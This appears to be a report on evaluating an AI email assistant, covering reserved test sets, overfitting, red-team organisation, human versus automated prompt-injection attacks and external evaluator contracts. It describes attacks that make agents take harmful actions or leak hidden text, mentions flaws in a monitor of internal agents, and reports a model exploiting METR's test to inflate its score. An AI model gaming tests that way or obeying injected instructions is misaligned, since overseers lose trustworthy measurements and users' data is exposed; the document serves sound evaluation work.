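This argument depends on every run having an independent 10% chance of finding each hard fault. If the generator instead finds the same two hard faults every time and never writes the kind of input that would expose the other 18, no number of runs will get the miss rate below 18%.

A developer can find out which situation it is in by running the unchanged generator eight more times and counting how many it finds of the failure classes that only people had found. A generator with an independent 10% chance of finding each class on each run should find about 57% of them. If it finds few or none, more runs would waste money. This check needs a supply of failures that the generator has missed, which is a reason to keep the floor even when automated tests find more failures than people do. The cyber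 challenge also relied on a source outside the competing systems, since the organisers could score the result as 54 out of 63 only because they knew what they had planted.

### How reserved tests wear out

A reserved test set loses value each time someone uses its result to choose what to do next. Suppose the developer tries 100 variants of the assistant on 1,000 reserved tests, and every variant has a true pass rate of 90%. Chance gives each score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring variant appears to pass 92.4% of the time even though it is no better than the others.

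| Equal variants tried | Apparent gain, 1,000 tests | Apparent gain, 4,000 tests | Apparent gain, 1,000 tests, scores correlated at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

The last column is often closer to real development. Variants of one assistant pass and fail mostly the same tests, so chance produces smaller differences between their scores.

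Selection does more harm when the developer hopes to see no failures. An assistant that fails on one email in 200 has a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. Among 100 independent variants with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes every test is 49%. A developer using the rule of three would then put that variant's failure rate below 0.3%, when it is 0.5%.

Exact scores can also reveal the answers. Suppose each test is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant should forward a document. A developer could change one submitted answer, see whether the score rises or falls by 0.1 points, and repeat this for all 1,000 questions. A team can slowly do the same thing without intending to, by keeping every change that raises the score and dropping every change that lowers it.

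### Revealing less with each use

The person who runs the tests can slow this down by reporting less. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a method for competitions in which people submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one point and the participant's best score is 90%, the leaderboard still shows 90% after an entry that scores 90.6%, so the participant learns only that the entry did not improve the score by a full point.

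The margin has to match the noise in the scores. In the example above, a one-point margin would still let some lucky variants through, while a three-point margin would stop most of them but also hide real two-point improvements.

Reducing the error under this scheme takes many more tests. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tests needed grows in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring slowly growing terms, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the largest acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many tests. If five teams at one company each get their own sequence of scores, the company counts as five accounts and needs five times as many tests. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method so that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4) rather than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of tests. Halving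 the error then takes 5.7 times as many tests.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a reusable holdout algorithm called Thresholdout, which has access to both the developer's own tests and the reserved ones. When the developer asks for a pass rate, Thresholdout calculates it on both sets. If the two figures are close, it reports the one from the developer's own tests, which reveals very little about the reserved set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the reserved figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

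The protection comes from differential privacy, which limits how much replacing any single test can change the probability of any set of answers. For Thresholdout, that probability can change by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)), where B is the budget, σ the noise level and n the number of reserved tests. With a budget of 50, noise of 0.02 (about two percentage points) and 10,000 tests, the limit is e^0.5, or about 1.6. With 1,000 tests it is e^5, or about 148, which offers hardly any protection. The reusable holdout is therefore better suited to large sets of cheap tests than to 1,000 cases that cost $30 each.

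For a small set, the simplest method is to report only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. After each "fail", the developer learns nothing except that it must try again, so it could have written down its whole sequence of attempts in advance. If it makes at most k attempts and passing means no failures in n tests, the 95% limit on the failure rate is

ln(k/0.05)/n.

With 1,000 tests, this gives a limit of 0.3% for one attempt and 0.6% for 20, so the set is still useful after 20 uses.

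All these methods assume that the developer sees only the reported result. Once an engineer reads the failed emails and fixes the assistant, no guarantee applies to those emails or similar ones.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

The evidence from ordinary machine learning is more reassuring than the theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recreated the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, which the researchers attribute to slightly harder images. But models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and their lead grew, which is hard to explain if years of selection had favoured models that scored well by luck.

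Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants saw their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and the organisers used another part for the final ranking. The two sets of scores showed little sign of substantial overfitting. This is probably partly because competing models were similar, as the last column of the table above suggests.

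Language models add a different risk, because they may have been trained on the tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new matching set written by people. Some models scored up to about eight points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models dropped little. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation.

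A developer who makes a few dozen careful comparisons therefore faces less risk from selection than the worst case suggests. The risk is greater if the test texts have entered the training data, or if the developer needs to distinguish a failure rate of 0.3% from one of 0.5%.

### Keeping tests private

Private tests can leak even if nobody steals a file. Testing a model that runs on another company's computers means sending that company the questions. A judge model hosted elsewhere receives both the questions and the replies. Contractors keep drafts, and a bug report may quote the test email that caused the failure.

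Benchmark organisers separate tests according to who might see them. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation kept a public set, a semi-private set for models reached over the internet, and a private set for competition entries that ran without internet access. The first version of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark, released in December 2024, had 12,000 prompts for developers to practise on and 12,000 hidden from them for official grades.

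FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, shows why the exact terms of access to a test matter. OpenAI paid for the creation of the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many outsiders learned this only after OpenAI had announced a high score. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch held back part of the set for independent checks. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but readers could not judge the score properly until they knew about OpenAI's access.

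Keeping the tests secret also means that fewer people can notice mistakes in them. If 3% of the reserved emails carry the wrong verdict, a perfect assistant will score 97%, and a team may waste weeks trying to repair behaviour that was right. The developer sees only that the assistant failed, so they cannot dispute a verdict as they could on a public set.

Scoring errors can be even larger than errors in the tests. An early version of Chen's grading program took the first letter in a reply that looked like an answer choice, so it misgraded models that explained their answers before giving them. Its accuracy figures were off by five percentage points on average, and by 26 for one model. Chen had kept the replies and could regrade them. Users of a private test that returns only a total score would be unable to notice such a mistake.

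### Custody, use and replacement

For the email assistant, a workable procedure has five parts.

1. Someone who works on neither the assistant nor the generator holds the reserved tests. The custodian runs them and returns only results agreed in advance, such as a pass or fail. For a small company, an outside firm may be the only practical choice.
2. Before the first run, two people who did not write a case check its verdict, and the custodian tries the scorer on replies whose correct grade is known. Each file also contains a unique string of random characters, so that developers can search their training data for it.
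3. The custodian logs every use: the date, the exact version of the assistant, who asked and why, which tests ran, what the custodian reported, and which outside companies received any text. Abandoned runs and runs with bad results stay in the log, because the number of attempts determines how far to trust the best one.
4. The custodian retires a set when it reaches its planned number of uses, when anyone on the development or generator team has read the cases, or when the random string turns up in training data. A set of 1,000 cases might serve for one release, with at most 20 attempts.
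5. Before retiring a set, the custodian runs it and its replacement on the same version of the assistant. If the version passes 92% of the old tests and 90% of the new ones, the difference is within chance for 1,000 tests each. If the gap is six points, the custodian can run both sets on an earlier version, as in the previous section, to see whether the assistant has adapted to the old tests.

A developer can run retired tests on every later version to catch old mistakes that return. If the emails contain nothing private, the developer can also publish the tests and invite corrections. If outsiders find wrong verdicts in 40 of 1,000 retired cases, and the same people wrote the current set by the same method, the current set probably has a similar number. The custodian then has reason to check it again before the next release.

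## Running a human red team, and how its results compare with automated attacks

Reserved tests cover failures that somebody has already thought of. A human red team can look for others, and the email assistant's budget includes 400 hours for this. The results depend heavily on choices the organiser makes before the attacks begin.

### Starting from the harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 exercises at Microsoft. It recommends choosing a harm first and then working back to the ways someone could cause it. It suggests that this order is more likely to produce findings that matter in real use than starting from a particular attack.

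The organiser then writes a threat model, which states who might cause the harm, what they control and what they want. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident, as well as attackers. One threat model for the email assistant could describe a scammer who can send messages to the user but cannot see the inbox. Another could describe a hurried user who has two contacts with the same surname.

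In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest asking of each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" If the hurried user's assistant sends a medical letter to the wrong contact, the mistake harms the person the letter describes, who may never have heard of the assistant.

Testers often don't specify who might be harmed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks, and found that they tended to assess risk for a generic population. Nineteen tested only single messages, although the paper cites work in which some models became 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the results are more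 informative about academic datasets than about product testing.

Testers can also shorten the list by considering what the target can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read text in an unusual encoding, in which case testing it with encoded instructions wastes time.

### Choosing people and giving them access

The team needs people who can recognise different kinds of failure. A security tester knows what a hostile sender would try. A letting agent can tell whether a polite reply to a landlord has accepted a rent increase. An ordinary user will ask for things neither would think of. OpenAI chose people with knowledge of science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias.

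Red teamers who speak other languages can catch problems that translated tests may miss. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a phone for a long time harms eyesight. In English the model was sarcastic and warned of blindness, while in Chinese it told the user not to worry. Another researcher noted that "that's a good question" is a normal reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. A team that translated its English tests into Korean and scored the answers automatically would probably miss the odd phrasing.

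None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computing, though some said such experts would help. With 400 hours, the email assistant's developer could hire ten people for 40 hours each: three security testers, three people who handle letting, employment or medical correspondence for a living, and four ordinary users. Several should speak Hindi or Turkish.

They also need a version of the assistant to attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access.

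| Version | What the team can learn | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early model without safeguards | What the model is capable of | Hard to use, and later changes may make the findings obsolete |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should | Differs from the product that users will get |
| Unreleased product with its safeguards | Whether the safeguards work together | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
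| Released product | How the whole service holds up | Users are already exposed |

The red team should spend most of its hours on the email assistant testing the unreleased product with its safeguards in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks that work on a model alone may not work on the full product, and that tests that leave out filters and databases can miss weaknesses in those parts. A few hours with the released product are still worthwhile, because only that version includes everything an attacker would face.

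API access lets testers run scripts, while the ordinary app shows them what users will experience. OpenAI has also used an interface that displays several replies to the same prompt side by side, which helps when replies vary.

### Briefing the team without steering it

A briefing usually describes the product, its safeguards, the priority areas and how to record results. Ahmad and colleagues give people open-ended instructions when looking for new risks, and more specific ones when testing a known threat.

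A list of known failures is useful for the second aim but harmful for the first, because testers will spend their time on variations of the listed failures. The organiser can withhold the list for the first 150 hours and then hand it out.

The blind period also gives a rough estimate of how many failure classes remain to be found. Suppose the developer's list has 20 classes and the team, without seeing the list, finds 24, including 15 that are on it. The team has found three-quarters of the listed classes. If it finds unlisted classes at the same rate, its 24 are three-quarters of a total of 32. The developer and the team have found 29 between them, so about three remain. This estimate is probably too low, because some classes are easy for everyone to find, which increases the overlap.

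### Recording attempts and scoring them

The organiser needs a record of failed attempts as well as successful ones to calculate a success rate, but people tend to write down only what worked. The record of each attempt should include the full exchange, the version of the assistant, the tester's goal, and a severity rating with the reason for it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the public contest with 13 models that CAISI also described. Participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. If the organisers had kept only the submissions, the models would have looked about four times as vulnerable overall.

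Someone other than the attacker should decide what counts as a success. In most of the contest's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether its reply to the user concealed the attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that used automated judges and let participants appeal to human experts. Appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because nobody appeals when the judge wrongly accepts one. The organiser should therefore also check a random sample of accepted attacks.

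Some exercises rely on people throughout, including for scoring. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a public event where a team of judges worked all weekend to score every report by hand. For some failures, there may be no good substitute for human judges. Padmakumar and colleagues used automated scorers for their trained attacker but would have preferred human ones, and they noted that judging some of its attacks takes specialist knowledge.

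Human judges still need a written rule for what counts as a failure. One interviewee wondered whether dangerous instructions count if they are fictional and would not work. Another could not decide how to judge prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Eight of the 22 interviewees used some human scoring, but most had no criteria for choosing the scorers.

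After scoring, the developer decides what to do with each finding. OpenAI first checks whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, it must write one or change how the model should behave. The red team shouldn't be responsible for repairs, because its members would then have a reason to find fewer problems. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams fix them.

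### Pay, prizes and disturbing material

Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest with a $40,000 prize pool and 464 participants. That is about $86 per person, or 15 cents per attempt, not counting the cost of running the contest. Few employers could buy attacks so cheaply. But the organisers had little control over where participants put their effort, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

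Prizes for each success encourage testers to repeat what works. That may suit a developer who wants training data, but a red team looking for new failure classes should pay testers by the hour, with a bonus for the first example of each class. Testers can then spend a day on an idea that doesn't work without losing money, and they have no reason to leave failed attempts out of the record.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can also harm testers psychologically, especially those from marginalised groups, because it involves thinking like an attacker and handling harmful content. They recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. This creates a difficult trade-off, because the people best able to recognise abuse in a minority language are often its targets. At a minimum, the organiser should describe the material before anyone signs up and let testers drop a topic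 without losing pay. Automated scoring can reduce how much of the material people have to read.

What the testers learn creates two further risks. If a technique leaks, it can help real attackers, so the organiser has to restrict access to the results. Early access may also give a tester an advantage in their own research or business.

### The Crucible data

The largest direct comparison of human and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a website of security puzzles run by the company Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, the user tries to make a language model reveal hidden text. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles over 400 days. It classified each session as manual or automated, using the number and timing of attempts and the judgements of two language models.

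The reported success rates are 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without. These are shares of user-puzzle pairs, so a person who eventually solves a puzzle counts as one success, however many attempts it took. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

| Approach to a puzzle | Number of user-puzzle pairs | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
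| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so its lead doesn't come simply from people automating the easier ones. But users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The classification also skews the comparison, because sessions of ten or fewer attempts were initially labeled manual, and someone who tried three prompts and left would usually count as a manual failure.

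Automated sessions also included far more attempts than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average cannot be right for all 868 sessions, because they would then contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated average is at most about 72, or up to about nine times as many. The comparison does not show how people would have done with the same number of attempts.

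Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, although the two medians give a ratio of 7.7. They also explain that the comparison favors manual solutions because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in a minute. On one puzzle requiring systematic search, manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8. On a database puzzle, automation was about twice as fast as manual work.

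### GPT-Red against people

The gap was much wider in OpenAI's comparison, where GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 and people succeeded in 13%. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the arena from the public contest, in scenarios that differed from those used to train it.

This is strong evidence that GPT-Red is good at reaching a goal it is given. The designers had already chosen the user's task, where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action to aim for. The target model was also several versions behind GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement does not state how many attempts each side made per scenario, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap came from one side making more attempts.

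A third result suggests that persistence mattered. OpenAI also gave the scenarios to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still and tended to query the target more often. It also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, so its training helped as well.

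People at least do much better than static tests. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers, including people, broke defences with no previously reported successful attacks.

### Why the success rates conflict

People succeeded on 47.6% of puzzles on Crucible, in 13% of scenarios in OpenAI's comparison, and in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts in the public contest, depending on the model. Because these rates count different things, they are not comparable measures of human skill.

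The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. Suppose a hostile email has a 5% chance of fooling the email assistant. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. One tester could correctly report 5% and another 40% for the same assistant. A reader cannot always convert one figure into the other, because some scenarios may be more vulnerable than others, as they were in CAISI's tests.

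| How an average of 5% per attempt arises | Scenarios with a success in ten attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Every scenario has a 5% chance | 40% |
| Half have a 10% chance and half have none | 33% |
| One in 20 always fails and the rest never do | 5% |

An attacker who learns from each reply can achieve a success rate above 40%. When OpenAI gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries, the model succeeded more often by revising one attack than by making independent attempts.

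Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of figure. One attack method's score of 89% came from choosing the best of 392 replies to each request, while another's 31% came from a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack method, drawing 50 replies to each with settings that made the replies more random. This approach succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best method in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

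Attackers' goals can also differ in whether they are harmful. That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. The study would have counted a model as less safe for answering the two acceptable requests, even though answering them was not a failure.

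Scoring errors can make attack success rates appear to differ when they are the same. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two assistants. On the first, the scorer catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The scorer is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scorer's errors separately for each target and each attack method. When comparing human and automated attacks, this means having experts check a sample of the scorer's results for each.

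The selection of participants has a similar effect. The public contest drew people with very different levels of skill, who chose which scenarios to attack and how long to keep trying. A team of ten professionals who worked through every scenario would probably have produced a different figure, and neither figure would show what people in general can do.

### Are people now mainly a bottleneck?

One view is that people slow down the search for attacks and should mostly be left out of it. OpenAI argues that human exercises take too long to design and run, and yield too few varied attacks for training. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that there are now more known techniques than any one operator can use fluently. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that Microsoft had too many products for fully manual testing to be practical. One interviewee had helped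 run contests that produced more than two million exchanges, far too many for people to read.

The opposing view is that people are needed to decide what to search for. GPT-Red's 84% came from scenarios that people had written. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech unexpectedly found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for this. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks can measure only harms that someone has already defined. When models became more persuasive, Microsoft's team built a working demonstration to test whether one could run a telephone scam. CSET considers automation useful for exercises with a clear scope but notes that what counts as a harm is often subjective.

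Developers' spending suggests they still see value in human attackers. The arena's organisers held further rounds through August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a three-week bounty that several laboratories are funding together for attacks on working agents. OpenAI calls human red-teaming critical and plans to continue it alongside GPT-Red.

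One weakness in the case for human red teaming is that its best examples are successes that companies chose to publish, without reporting the hours that found nothing. People also don't automatically bring new goals. Interviewees who reused existing datasets usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm too, and 20 of the 22 interviewees thought of red teaming mainly as a search for inputs that break the model. If the organiser gives ten people a fixed list of goals, GPT-Red would probably do the same work better.

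The two views are compatible on the current evidence. Machines seem better than humans at pursuing a given goal, at least for prompt injections and puzzles, but neither Crucible nor OpenAI's comparison tested whether humans or machines are better at choosing the goal.

An experiment could separate the effect of who chooses the goals from the effect of who carries out the attacks by giving four teams the same budget and the same version of the email assistant. In the first team, people choose the goals and carry out the attacks. In the second, people choose the goals and a model attacks. In the third, a model chooses the goals and people attack, and in the fourth, a model does both. Experts who do not know which team produced a failure then judge whether it is real and how serious it is. People are still needed to choose goals if the second team finds many serious failure classes that the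 fourth misses, but not if the fourth finds as many as the second.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes several suitable measures: unique confirmed failures per unit of time, their severity, how reliably they recur, and how much they differ from known attacks. It also proposes counting how many of six threat categories a method reaches, but that measure would not suit this experiment because it leaves out failures outside those categories, which people are supposed to be good at finding.

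The experiment would need to cover several products, because one assistant would not settle the matter. If the second team found 12 serious classes and the fourth found six, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time between equally good teams. Ideally, the experiment would also include a later check of which team had anticipated the failures that users reported.

### People steering a generator

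Many teams have people choose what to test and use a generator to produce the many similar tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced an early system of this kind, AdaTest, in 2022. A language model suggested tests on a topic, a person kept the useful ones, and the model used those to suggest more.

OpenAI did something similar for DALL-E 3. Human red-teamers first found gaps in areas such as misleading images, and GPT-4 then wrote more prompts based on theirs. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. This gave OpenAI a test for those gaps that it could run on later versions.

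Mulla and colleagues also recommend combining human ideas with automated execution, but their data do not show that it works better. Users who mixed the two solved 63.1% of puzzles, a smaller share than those who only automated. This is probably because many of them wrote a program only after failing by hand, so the harder cases ended up in the mixed group.

A session on the email assistant might go as follows. The letting agent notices that the assistant has answered a landlord's proposed rent increase with "That's fine, thank you". She writes three similar emails, and the generator produces 300 versions with different amounts, tones and languages. The scorer flags 60 of the assistant's replies as agreeing to something. She reads 30 of them, discards those that only acknowledge the message, and sees that most of the rest are replies to emails that set a deadline. She then asks the generator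 for emails with deadlines from employers, schools and insurers. The generator gave her enough examples to see the pattern, and she used the pattern to set a goal that was not on anyone's list.

Her choices can also narrow the range of failures the generator produces, because she will keep the ones she recognises and discard the rest. A second person should therefore start from the same three emails without seeing her selections. The organiser should also withhold a few of the team's findings from the generator and later check whether it finds them unaided. If it starts to find most of them, the developer can move some of the red team's hours to problems the generator still misses.

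## Bringing in external testers

A developer decides what its own red team attacks and what happens to the team's report. It gives up at least some of that control when it brings in an external tester. The email assistant's budget covers 300 hours of external testing, and the value of those hours depends on the contract as well as on the tester's skill.

### What an outsider adds

External testers start from different assumptions than the developers do. The assistant's engineers might assume that users read every draft before approving it, because they do. A tester who has watched letting agents approve replies in batches of twenty would check what happens when nobody reads the draft. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, external assessors bring independent methods, specialised expertise and fresh perspectives. It adds that internal teams know their own systems better,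 so outside tests can't replace the developer's.

An outsider also has less to lose if the release slips. At a 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker reported on, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outsider who hopes for another contract has a stake too, but usually a smaller one than an employee who has spent a year working towards the launch.

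A tester with the right to publish also makes it hard for the developer to hide a bad result. Suppose the assistant has a serious fault and the developer hires five outside testers, each with a 70% chance of finding it. There is only a 0.2% chance that all five miss the fault, but an 83% chance that at least one does, so a developer that can choose which report to release will usually have one that doesn't mention the fault. Readers would see a competent test by a real outsider and wouldn't know about the other four.

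### Independence of method, money and publication

A tester is independent in method if it chooses what to test and how, in funding if its income doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and in publication if it can report its findings without the developer's permission. Many testers are independent in only one or two of these ways.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in September 2026, combines broad access with weak financial independence. Accenture's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other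 significant business with the company they assess. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is more financially independent. It takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, and it controls its own research methods. But according to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Such ties are hard to avoid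 in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has also worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths.

METR had little freedom to publish independently in a pilot review at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj, 2026), OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations.

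A university laboratory with its own grant and full freedom to publish may still run only the tests the developer supplies. Its report would be honest but would have the same gaps as the developer's.

### Terms to settle before work starts

The contract should name the exact version of the system to be tested, including its standing instructions and tools, and the date when the developer will stop changing it. Developers often change a product after the test, sometimes in response to it. When they do, the external tester should rerun every failure and a sample of the passes on the version that users will get.

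The failures a tester can see depend on how much access she has. With only the ordinary app, she can read the assistant's replies but may miss that it forwarded a document without saying so. Tool logs would show the document being sent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes giving evaluators a model's written reasoning when they need it to judge whether the model is deceiving them or holding back. The contract should also name the engineers who will answer questions, since a tester can spend days working out something an engineer could explain in a minute.

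External testers are often short of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model. It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

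A similar cut would badly weaken the test of the email assistant. At half an hour per case, 300 hours is enough for 600 cases, and if the assistant passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on its failure rate. If the tester gets four days instead of 20, with the same number of people, it has 60 hours, enough for 120 cases. The limit then rises to 2.5%, even if every case is independent and the scorer misses nothing.

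The parties also have to decide whether to test with the safeguards on or off. As with the red team, most of the hours should go to testing the product with its safeguards on. A few hours with them off will show how much the product relies on them.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy, just as developers do, for example to keep the developer from seeing their reserved tests. Since the tests pass through the developer's servers, the contract should forbid the developer from training on them or showing them to its engineers, and set a date for deleting them.

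The terms between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, are a useful starting point for rules on publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns in conversations with employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This is better than silence because readers would know that something is missing, but the developer still controls evidence that only its employees can give.

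Finally, the contract should state which findings would delay the release. If the developer and the tester decide this after testing, with a launch date set, they are likely to argue about whether a failure is serious. For the email assistant, the rule could be that release waits if a stranger's message makes the assistant send out a private document and the attack succeeds in at least one of 20 repeats. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 repeats. The developer and the tester should also agree on a third person to settle disputes about whether a finding qualifies.

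### A checklist for published tests

Readers who were not party to the contract have to work out its terms from the report. *Audit Cards* (2025) surveyed 28 earlier works and proposed a template covering six kinds of information: the auditor's identity, the scope, the method, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. OpenAI's playbook covers the technical side in more detail, including the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, and the checks on validity. But it omits who paid the tester and who could change the report, which is a notable gap because outsiders test OpenAI itself. The checklist below therefore draws on both documents.

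1. Who ran the test, who paid, and what other ties does the tester have to the developer?
2. What claim does the test support: what the system can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another system?
3. Which version, tools and safeguards did the tester use, and do users get the same ones?
4. How many days, attempts and how much computing did the tester have, and were results still changing when they ran out?
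5. What did the tester ask to see and not receive?
6. How many trials were there, and exactly how many failed?
7. Who or what scored the responses, and did people check a sample?
8. Did the target show signs of recognising the test?
9. Could the developer edit, delay or block the report, and does the report mark what it removed?
10. What did the developer change afterwards, and did the tester confirm that the change worked?

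The answers to some of these questions can greatly change a headline score. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, improved performance on simulated hacking tasks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. Reporting only the lower-budget score would have understated what the model could do.

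Checking the scorer matters just as much. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates how long a task can be before a model is likely to fail at it. Its initial figure for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the model's successes and found that it had achieved some of them by exploiting the test. When METR discounted these, the figure fell to about 6 hours.

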